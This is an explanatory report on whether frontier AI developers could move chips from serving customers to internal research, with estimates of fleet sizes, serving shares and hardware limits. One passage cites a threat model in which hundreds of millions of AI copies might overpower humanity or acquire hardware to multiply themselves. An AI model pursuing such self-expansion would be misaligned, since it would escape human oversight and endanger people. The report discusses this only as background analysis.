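# Redirecting commercial AI inference capacity to internal AI research

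## What would it mean to redirect an inference fleet?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run them on very large fleets of specialised chips. They use part of each fleet to serve customers, including people who type into a chatbot and businesses whose software sends requests to the model. They use the rest to develop the next model. Redirection means reassigning chips from serving customers to research.

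In the simplest case, a developer closes its chatbot, stops serving business customers, and gives all the freed chips to its own researchers for thirty days. It loses a month's revenue and probably some customers for good. The value of the extra computing power depends on how the company was using its chips before and on what its researchers were short of.

### What the chips do

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. During training, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. During inference, the parameters stay fixed, and the model responds to a request by producing one token at a time until the answer is complete. A chatbot may stop after a few hundred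 tokens, while an agent, a model that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps, can go on for days.

Chips differ, so comparing fleets requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100 chip, which is 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip has a peak of 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100. The unit measures only theoretical arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips.

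Chips that run finished models for customers, paying or free, are serving compute. Everything else a developer uses is development compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took only 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research and development computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the remainder goes to experiment compute, the chips that train and test trial models, and some goes to generating artificial training data and to models that are never released. Development compute also includes internal agents, the copies of a company's own models that write code and run jobs for its staff. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI*, a report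 on an expert workshop, that leading developers often use new models this way before releasing them.

How much research compute a company would gain by cutting off its customers depends on how it splits its compute between inference and development. Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 inference bill at $1.8 billion, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, so cutting off every customer that year would have added a little over a third to its development compute. By 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the same decision would have roughly doubled development compute. OpenAI's fleet reached about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by December of that year.

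### Training that is mostly inference

Although invoices clearly separate serving from training, the computation overlaps, because one of the main training methods, reinforcement learning, consists largely of inference.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The developer takes a batch of tasks whose results a program or another model can check, such as mathematics problems or software bugs. The current model makes several attempts at each task, called rollouts, and the checker scores them. In a common variant called GRPO, each attempt then gets a weight equal to its score minus the average score for all attempts at that task, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. The updated model goes back to the machines that generate attempts, and the process repeats.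 If every attempt at a task scores the same, all the weights are zero and the chip time used to generate those attempts is wasted. Because the model changes with each update, old attempts become less useful for training, so the chips must keep generating new ones.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compiles measurements of the share of each training step spent on generation. Earlier studies put it at roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, for tasks with long answers, over 90 percent. The paper's own tests gave 49 percent, rising to 58 percent when the model reasoned at greater length.

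Those figures are shares of time, but the developer Reflection has published a share of chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes about four weeks of reinforcement learning for its Beam model on some 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips on inference for every one on training. Around four-fifths of the chips were therefore generating attempts, or rollouts, and they produced over 100 million. Beam's pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned to predict text, used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Measured in chip-days, the reinforcement learning was about twice the pretraining, so inference took up more than half of the chip time in the two stages together. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by contrast, reports an even split for a model trained to operate computers, with 32 eight-chip machines for training and 32 for rollouts.

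A fleet that can only do inference can still help make models by generating rollouts, the sample outputs used in reinforcement learning. Gholipour and colleagues note that rollouts use the same inference software as serving customers, though the demands differ. A slow answer to a customer delays only that customer, but in the simplest form of reinforcement learning a slow rollout delays the whole update, and the token probabilities computed by the inference machines have to agree with those computed by the training machines.

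### Three uses for the freed chips

A developer could use the freed chips to run automated researchers, which are agents that do the work of human AI researchers with little or no supervision. They form hypotheses, write code for experiments, monitor the runs, and interpret the results. Tom Davidson, who studies this prospect at the nonprofit Forethought, told Transformer for its article *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. Adding thousands more would be transformative if a shortage of researchers is what holds progress back.

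The company could instead use the freed chips for experiments or a larger training run. This helps when the company has more good ideas than it can test.

A lab could instead let its existing models think longer about a few chosen problems. This uses many more tokens on each answer without adding researchers or experiments, and it suits questions where one excellent answer is worth far more than a thousand decent ones. However, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levels out past a certain number of tokens.

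A recent experiment gives some sense of how much the gains from researchers and from experiments can differ. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 worked to improve a small language model, with eight GPUs each and no research advice from humans. In 104 hours they raised its average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, matching the version the model's maker had released. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which 9 percent went to the agents' own inference and the rest to GPU time for the jobs they launched. The agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for those jobs, which occupied the GPUs for 93 percent of the available hours.

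Four more agents on the same GPUs would mostly have lengthened the queue. They might not have brought many new ideas either, since the original four had all settled on the same body of training data within the first hour. Zhou and colleagues name this narrowness as the clearest limit they saw. More GPUs would have shortened the wait, but experiments had diminishing returns. The score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost another $8,000. This was one campaign on a very small model, so the 9 percent should not be carried over to a frontier laboratory. It does illustrate a real imbalance, though. Testing ideas cost much more than generating them, so redirecting capacity only to generating ideas would have achieved little.

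### Running copies on the chips that trained them

The idea that a developer could suddenly field an enormous AI workforce is older than today's customer fleets, and began with the hardware used for training. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it. Beam, for example, processed 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, and a single copy writing ten tokens a second would need about 75,000 years to write that many. Once training ends, the chips are free to run a great many copies at once.

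Holden Karnofsky put a number on this in 2022, in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do more or less any intellectual task a person can do from a computer. Drawing on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training it would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The rest is division:

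10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky noted that this would be over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He was discussing whether that many AIs could overpower humanity, but the arithmetic does not depend on that question.

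The number of copies depends on the two inputs and on chips doing useful work at the same rate in training and inference. If each copy needs ten times as much computation, a tenth as many can run. Denain and Wu assume in their estimates that chips reach a lower share of their peak speed in inference than in training, which also reduces the number. Changes in models since 2022 point to fewer copies too. A model that reaches human level only by reasoning at length needs more computation for each task, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes that a developer could therefore run fewer copies at the same time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) likewise expects the first human-level models to have less impact if their abilities come from heavy inference in use.

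Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a smaller count in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes repurposing the training resources to run "millions of instances", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on the size of cluster he expects by about 2027. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a million workers at 100 times human speed do as much work as a hundred million at ordinary speed.

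Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions all such counts by asking where the next model will be trained if the training chips are busy running copies of the last one. Its very rough guess is that laboratories use 60 percent of their computing for customers, 30 percent for training the next model and 10 percent for experiments. On this view, automated researchers have to take their chips from experiments, which are already the bottleneck, so it makes sense to run none unless they have better ideas than the best humans.

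Zero is too strong a claim, because automated researchers also write code and fix failed runs, and their share of the cost in the *Athanor* campaign was small. The objection about training chips is sound, but a fleet built for customers changes the argument because its chips are not being used for training. By Inference Magazine's own guess, a developer that dropped its customers would free 60 percent of its compute without touching the rest. If it could use all the freed compute for experiments, it would have seven times as much experiment compute as before while still training its next model.

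The customer fleet differs from Karnofsky's training cluster in other ways too. It is available at any time, while the training cluster is free only between runs. It already has the inference software installed and the models loaded. Its size depends on customer demand, so a popular product gives its developer a larger reserve even if no one planned one. However, unlike the training cluster, the customer fleet can't be redirected without losing sales. Epoch AI also points out that a developer may lack the control to redirect capacity to research when Amazon, Google or Microsoft host its models for their own cloud customers.

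### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose, for illustration, that the shutdown triples the research a company does each month. If the chips go back to serving customers after thirty days, the company has done three months' research in one, and it returns to its old pace with a two-month head start. If it keeps the chips on research, it continues at three times the pace it would otherwise have had, but that multiple does not grow.

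Unlike a one-time increase, a rise in the growth rate has an effect that compounds. Suppose research effort was growing by 5 percent a month and the rate rises to 10 percent. After a year, the company is doing about 1.75 times the research it would have done otherwise, which is less than if its research effort had tripled overnight. The multiple reaches about three after two years, and after three years it is above five and still rising.

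Karnofsky distinguished the initial several hundred million AI copies, which he called "just a starting point", from the growth that could follow. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Either could start a feedback loop in which more copies lead to still more copies. Toner and colleagues call the general pattern compounding acceleration. When it comes from better algorithms alone, without more chips, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

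Whether a one-time jump in research leads to faster growth depends on what the extra research finds. If a month of research yields a way to run models at half the cost, the company's fleet can do twice the work, even after the customers return. For growth to keep speeding up, each doubling of research effort has to more than double the work the fleet can do, because discoveries get harder to make. *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* argues that computing hardware far exceeded this threshold, since computing power rose a million-fold while the industry's need for researchers rose 18-fold, which is more than four doublings of computing power for each doubling of researchers. But that record includes gains from decades of building new factories, which a month of redirected chips would not provide.

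Davidson, who takes the feedback loop seriously, told Transformer that limited computing power was "the strongest objection" to it. Redirection eases that limit only once, because a developer that has already cut off its customers can't take more capacity from them the following month.

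## How much compute goes to serving customers?

A developer can take capacity from its customers only once, so its possible gain depends on the size of its fleet and the fraction that serves customers. Outsiders can estimate the size of the largest fleets to within a factor of two or three. The fraction serving customers is harder to estimate, because most of the evidence comes from leaks, investor documents and press accounts of a share prospectus.

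### The size of the fleets

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference on both rented and owned chips.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
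| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million by then. OpenAI may have had a narrow lead, but its range overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that the order could easily be reversed. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also run AI for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements, and outsiders don't know exactly how much capacity goes to the frontier labs.

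The OpenAI estimate starts from electricity. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI split each year's added power among chips according to the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing up to two quarters for the chips to go into service. It then estimated the number of each type of chip by dividing that type's power by the amount one chip needs, including a share of the server and the equipment around it.

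An H100 needs about 1,450 watts on this count. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but provides as much compute as 2.53 H100s. After small corrections, Epoch AI's central figure for OpenAI's power is 1,950 megawatts. That would supply about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if the fleet held only H100s, and about 2.4 million if it held only GB200s. The estimate of 1.74 million reflects a mix of chips. Epoch gives a 90 percent chance that OpenAI's gigawatts cover only computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other building loads, the fleet is smaller than estimated.

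Cloud spending provides another way to estimate a fleet. Dividing a year's bill by the hourly price of an H100, and by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives the number of chips the developer could have rented all year. Because fleets grow so fast, Epoch AI first converts annual totals into a rate of spending at the end of the year. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which implies a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour, the sum is:

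$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The spending method puts its fleet at 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the estimate based on electricity. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000 H100-equivalents.

Anthropic's figure for 2025 is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. The power and spending figures could both be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them. It relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. There is also some physical evidence of a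 large fleet. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

### OpenAI's split

OpenAI's 2024 figures, $5 billion for development and $1.8 billion for inference, put serving at roughly a quarter of the total. The $5 billion involves some guesswork. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research compute. Assuming three years would raise that to $3 billion and lower serving's share from 26 to 23 percent. The underlying documents also date from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

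Serving grew faster than development in 2025. The analyst firm Sacra estimates OpenAI's inference costs that year at $8.4 billion, about 52 percent of the reported cloud bill. This is consistent with Epoch's description of a roughly even split, although both may rely on the same reporting.

OpenAI's audited accounts point to a lower share. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron reported what the company paid Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue (what a company spends to deliver the products it sells), and $0.53 billion under sales and marketing. Serving customers made up 36 percent of these payments excluding sales and marketing, or 38 percent if all the sales and marketing money also went on serving.

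Payments to Microsoft are an imperfect measure of compute. They leave out other suppliers, and they probably include things other than chips, since they exceed the whole cloud bill in Epoch's data. Still, audited figures deserve some weight alongside second-hand totals. Serving plausibly took between 36 and 52 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

The share of compute that goes to serving customers may be falling again. Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for OpenAI's inference costs in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year. If both figures hold and cover the same kinds of spending, serving customers will take about 28 percent.

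### Anthropic's split

Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference costs from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, which means that delivering the product cost the other 60 percent of its $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion. If all of that was inference compute, serving customers accounted for 40 percent of the $6.8 billion spent on training and inference. The reported cloud bill was also $6.8 billion, which suggests that the assumption is not far off.

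Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before a planned sale of shares, contains newer figures, but press accounts of them conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, plus $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research and development, for a total of $12.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) put the total for all compute and infrastructure at $8.945 billion, which is less than Kahn's figure for research and development alone.

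The lower total is almost certainly right. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile updated with figures from an amended prospectus, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which leaves exactly $8.945 billion for the first half. The $2.4 billion also looks sound. It is about 15 percent of the first half's $16.286 billion in revenue, which fits the margin that Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* took from the filing.

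The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries. This explanation relies on calculations from press and analyst accounts, not on the expense tables in the filing, so the conflict is not fully settled. If the explanation is correct, and if all of the cost of revenue was compute, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on development compute, and 27 percent of its total compute spending went to serving. If Kahn was right about the $9.7 billion, serving's share was 20 percent.

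Serving's share of compute spending had also fallen. Kahn reported that the cost of revenue rose 135 percent from a year earlier, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Total compute and infrastructure expense was $2.334 billion in that period, which puts serving at about 44 percent. Over the following year, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold while its serving costs slightly more than doubled, and most of the extra compute spending went to development.

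### Where serving rivals development

The table below compares these splits with those of MiniMax and Z.ai, which Epoch AI based on the companies' prospectuses. The last column shows how much a developer's development compute would increase if it could move all its serving compute to development, assuming a dollar buys the same amount of compute in either use.

| Developer and period | Development compute | Serving compute | Serving share | Increase in development compute |
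|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 36% |
| OpenAI, 2025, from the cloud bill | $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion | 52% | 106% |
| OpenAI, 2025, from payments to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.0–6.6 billion | 36–38% | 57–62% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | 66% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% | 37% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 27% |
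| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 5% |

Serving used more compute than development in only one row, OpenAI in 2025 measured by its cloud bill, and the difference was slight. At Anthropic, serving was fairly close to development in 2025 but well below it by the middle of 2026. At MiniMax and Z.ai, development was far larger throughout. Serving's share is always below the 60 percent that Inference Magazine guessed for laboratories in general, so calculations that start from that guess overstate what these companies could gain.

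It is unclear how much compute Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use to serve customers, because the estimates of their fleets cover only total capacity. Google's share might well be large, since its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. But the number of users doesn't reliably indicate how many chips are needed to serve them, because one programmer running agents all day can use more computing than a great many people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question.

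### What distorts the figures

Compute used by free users is the hardest to trace, because a company can count it as a marketing expense instead of a cost of revenue, on the grounds that a free product attracts paying customers. OpenAI may be doing something like this. The $8.4 billion estimate for its inference in 2025 is higher than the $7.5 billion Zitron reported for its entire cost of revenue, and some of its payments to Microsoft were recorded under sales and marketing. But the link to free users is a guess, and the gap could exist only because the two figures come from different sources.

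The same practice at Anthropic could leave some serving compute out of the cost of revenue, but it would have to leave out $2.1 billion for serving to have reached half of the company's compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue and its $693 million operating loss imply total operating costs of about $17.0 billion. If the $9.7 billion is the whole research budget, $4.9 billion went on everything besides research and the cost of revenue. The omitted serving compute would have to make up more than two-fifths of that $4.9 billion.

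Cloud companies host some developers' models for their own customers, which distorts comparisons between developers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI does not pay for, and Epoch AI thinks this capacity could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI's figures probably exclude this capacity. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to host its models, so its figures include them.

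Epoch AI estimates that this hosting took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It started from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies as their share of sales. If their share was 20 to 40 percent, sales were $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, and Epoch settled on roughly $1 billion. If Anthropic could not have redirected those chips, cutting off its customers in 2025 would have raised development compute by about 50 percent instead of 66 percent.

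The share of compute that serves customers is also harder to measure when a developer's own agents run on the same machines, because someone has to decide how to divide the cost. Internal use may already be substantial. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a warning in the amended prospectus that the company may "imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". As internal agents take a larger share of the fleet, a developer gradually makes the same shift that redirection would make all at once, which leaves less capacity to redirect.

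The share of compute assigned to serving overstates how much customers use. Demand varies over the day, and a developer that wants to answer promptly in the busiest hour needs more chips than it does at other times. If average demand is 60 percent of the peak, customers need only 60 percent of the chip time the developer pays for, which leaves 40 percent spare. If the spare chips sit idle, the developer could use them for research every night without losing customers. If it already uses them for reinforcement learning rollouts, ending service to customers would free less compute than the serving budget pays for. Developers can also use the quiet hours for paid work. Anthropic, for instance, charges less for batches of requests that do not need an immediate answer.

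Finally, serving's share of spending can differ from its share of chips, because some capacity costs more. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter. Serving's share of the bill overstates its share of the chips if most of the expensive capacity served customers, and understates it if most went to research.

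### How fast the totals are growing

OpenAI's power capacity has roughly tripled each year. Its computing power has grown faster, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The 1.74 million at the end of 2025 was about 17 times the 2023 figure. Spending grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, and the $50 billion commitment for 2026 would roughly triple it.

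Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster. Its reported cloud spending rose 2.7 times in 2025. According to Sacra, its compute and infrastructure expense in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier. Sacra's figures imply that the expense was about $3.4 billion in the first quarter, $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. Some of the third-quarter increase reflects the higher price of short-term capacity, so the number of chips probably grew less than spending did. Anthropic has signed commitments that require it to spend $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, over three times what it appears to have spent on compute in the previous twelve months.

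Redirection looks smaller when compared with ordinary growth on this scale. If a developer's compute triples every year, it doubles in about seven and a half months. A company that splits its compute evenly between customers and development would double its development compute by dropping all its customers, so it would reach that level seven or eight months early. For Anthropic, with its early 2026 split and spending that grows 4.3-fold a year, the 37 percent gain equals less than three months of growth.

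## Can serving hardware do research work?

The gains estimated so far assume that a chip taken from customers is worth as much to researchers as one they already have. This was close to true in late 2025. OpenAI mostly used Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of the power in Anthropic's fleet, and that Nvidia GPUs and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) drew most of the rest. All of these chips can train models as well as run them. But developers are starting to add chips that only do inference, and some research needs thousands of chips in one place.

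### Prefill and decode

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and the cache from memory again.

The slower of the two jobs, fetching parameters or doing arithmetic, limits the chip's speed. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. If a parameter takes up one byte, the chip does 8,192 operations per byte fetched when it processes a 4,096-token prompt, because it uses the same parameter for every token in the prompt. When it writes one token of a single answer, it does only two operations per byte fetched.

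OpenAI's new Jalapeño chip shows how large the mismatch is. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it can perform 3.4 quadrillion 8-bit operations and fetch 15.4 trillion bytes each second:

3.4 × 10^15 operations ÷ 15.4 × 10^12 bytes = about 221 operations per byte.

Prefill does so much arithmetic per byte of data fetched that the chip's arithmetic speed limits it. Decode for a single request is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data, and would use less than 1 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

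Developers reduce this waste by answering many requests in one batch, so that each fetched parameter is used for all of them. On these figures, about 110 simultaneous requests would balance the two limits. However, each request has its own cache, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reading those caches stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. The caches also fill the memory, as *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) notes. *SPAD* (2025) found exceptions to the general pattern, with large batches pushing decode towards the arithmetic limit and very short or very long prompts pushing prefill towards the memory limit.

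Prefill and decode also need different networks. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that training needs high-bandwidth links, while decode sends small, frequent messages and depends more on latency. Because prefill resembles training and decode does not, operators often run the two phases on separate servers. Some machines in a fleet divided this way suit experiments better than others.

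### Chips built for serving

Ma and Patterson write that for years, inference hardware was mostly a smaller version of training hardware. Google has since split its TPU line into training and inference chips, and Nvidia and OpenAI have introduced chips designed for inference. The table compares these inference chips with TPU 8t, Google's training chip.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Memory bandwidth per chip | Chips in one rack or pod | Suited to training? |
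|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | about 210 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 9,600 | Yes, it is built for it |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,152 | Less efficient than TPU 8t |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 216 GB | 15.4 TB/s | 2,048 | Not designed for it |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 256 | No |

The TPU bandwidths come from NAND Research. TPU 8i is the easiest of the three inference chips to redirect. In Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat wrote that "both chips can run various workloads" and that specialising them made each more efficient. The two chips also support the same programming frameworks, so researchers could move code between them without rewriting it from scratch.

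Nvidia's Groq 3 is the clearest example of a chip that cannot usefully train large models. It keeps data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the chip, which takes up so much space that each chip holds only 500 megabytes. Nvidia sells the chip in racks called LPX, which speed up decode alongside its general-purpose Rubin GPUs. Each rack has 256 chips, with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total, and 12 terabytes of slower memory. StorageReview (2026) reports that LPX replaced an earlier plan for a rack specialised in prefill. Nvidia announced full production of LPX in August 2026, and Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* reports that Nebius was the first AI cloud company to buy it.

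Cerebras has the closest equivalent to Groq's design, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). It makes each processor from a whole wafer of silicon. Cerebras also relies on SRAM, but its machines can train models, and the company used them to build Cerebras-GPT in 2023. Ma and Patterson point out that language models outgrew the on-chip memory of both companies' processors, so both had to add external memory.

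Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom, is harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that it "isn't designed for training new models", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) contrasts it with Rubin, which handles both training and inference. That does not make training physically impossible, because the chip has plenty of memory and can do general 32-bit arithmetic. Shan, Xie and Nanos saw it run a fluid simulation and the video game Doom (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026). But its highest speed depends on 4-bit numbers, which may be too coarse for training according to Tom's Hardware, and OpenAI would have to write and test training software for it.

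These chips complicate any count of computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A Jalapeño counts as 1.7 H100s and a full LPX rack as about 159, so a developer could greatly increase its total without increasing its capacity for training experiments.

So far the effect is small. Axios reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually over 2027, with most of that year's output coming late in the year. Redirecting capacity in 2026 would mostly involve general-purpose chips, though that might no longer be true in 2028.

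### What each kind of research needs

The table shows what four kinds of research would require from a redirected fleet.

| Work | Memory | Number precision | Links between chips | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running agents | Parameters and long caches | Usually 4 or 8 bits | Within a server or rack | Almost anywhere |
| Generating reinforcement learning attempts | Parameters and long caches | Close enough to match the training machines | Within a rack, plus a route for updated parameters | Preferably near the training machines |
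| Small experiments | About 16 bytes per parameter, plus working data | Usually 16 bits, with some 32-bit values | Within a server or rack | Anywhere with the training data |
| Large training runs | The same per parameter, for a much larger model | Usually 8 or 16 bits, with some 32-bit values | Fast links among thousands of chips | One large site, or a few with special methods |

The 16 bytes come from a common training recipe, which uses two bytes for the parameter itself, two for its gradient (the adjustment computed from the latest data), and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that steady the updates. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 0.5 terabytes to serve with 4-bit numbers. Training it takes 16 terabytes, 32 times as much, before counting the working data. One rack of 128 Jalapeño chips could hold that, but it would fill the SRAM of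 125 LPX racks.

### Agents

Almost all of a serving fleet, including the inference-only chips, could run internal agents, because running them is the same work as answering customers. Agents that work for hours build up large caches, so each chip may handle fewer agents than short chats. But a researcher's agent rarely needs to answer within a second. Ma and Patterson note that offline inference has no such time limit, so the developer can make batches as large as memory allows.

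A shortage of ordinary processors (CPUs) is more likely. An agent that writes code has to run it, and developers usually give each agent a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where mistakes can't damage anything else. When customers use coding agents, the code often runs on the customers' machines. If the developer replaces those customers with its own agents, it has to supply all the sandboxes itself.

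Chip makers have begun to plan for the CPUs that agents need to run tools. Google doubled the number of CPU hosts per server in TPU 8i, according to Vahdat. NVIDIA promotes its Vera CPUs partly as a way to keep expensive GPUs busy while agents use tools. Older serving sites may have too few CPUs, but a developer can rent more from a cloud company and connect them over a network, because agents exchange much less data with their tools than chips exchange with each other during training.

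### Attempts for reinforcement learning

Any serving chip that can run the model can generate attempts, but the developer also needs chips that can train. A developer redirecting a fleet of general-purpose chips would use about four-fifths of them for attempts and the rest for training if it followed the split Reflection used for Beam, or half for each if it followed the split in *Qwen-CUA*. If all the freed chips were inference-only, the developer would have to take the training chips from its existing research.

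Distance matters too, because every inference machine needs the updated model. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a link carrying 5 billion bits a second. That delay is tolerable when each attempt at a task takes several hours, but if attempts take two minutes, the machines would spend much of their time running an outdated model. The developer could send the longest tasks to distant sites and keep short ones near the training chips.

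Numerical precision is also a problem, because the token probabilities on the two sets of machines have to agree. Those from a serving system that uses 4-bit numbers to save money may differ too much. Switching the system to 8-bit numbers doubles the memory its parameters occupy and roughly halves the rate at which the chip can fetch them.

### Small experiments

Scattered sites are much less of a problem for small experiments, since each experiment can run on a single server or rack. In the *Athanor* campaign, each agent used only eight GPUs. Converge Digest describes rack-scale Trainium servers with 64 chips and 6 terabytes of shared memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that memory could hold the training state of a model with up to 375 billion parameters, though the limit would be lower in practice because working data also takes up memory.

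Nearly all the general-purpose chips in a serving fleet could therefore run small experiments. Copying the data is also manageable. Beam's entire pretraining set of 23.8 trillion tokens would occupy about 95 terabytes at four bytes per token and take 42 hours to copy at 5 billion bits a second. A small experiment needs only a fraction of that data.

This greatly affects how useful redirection would be, because in *Athanor* the agents spent most of their time waiting for experiments. A general-purpose serving fleet could run both the agents and the experiments, while a fleet of Groq chips could run only the agents. A developer that wants to be able to redirect its capacity therefore has a reason not to rely too heavily on inference-only chips, even if they serve customers more cheaply.

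However, researchers often need to test whether an improvement that works on a small model also works on a larger one, and those tests can require hundreds or thousands of linked chips.

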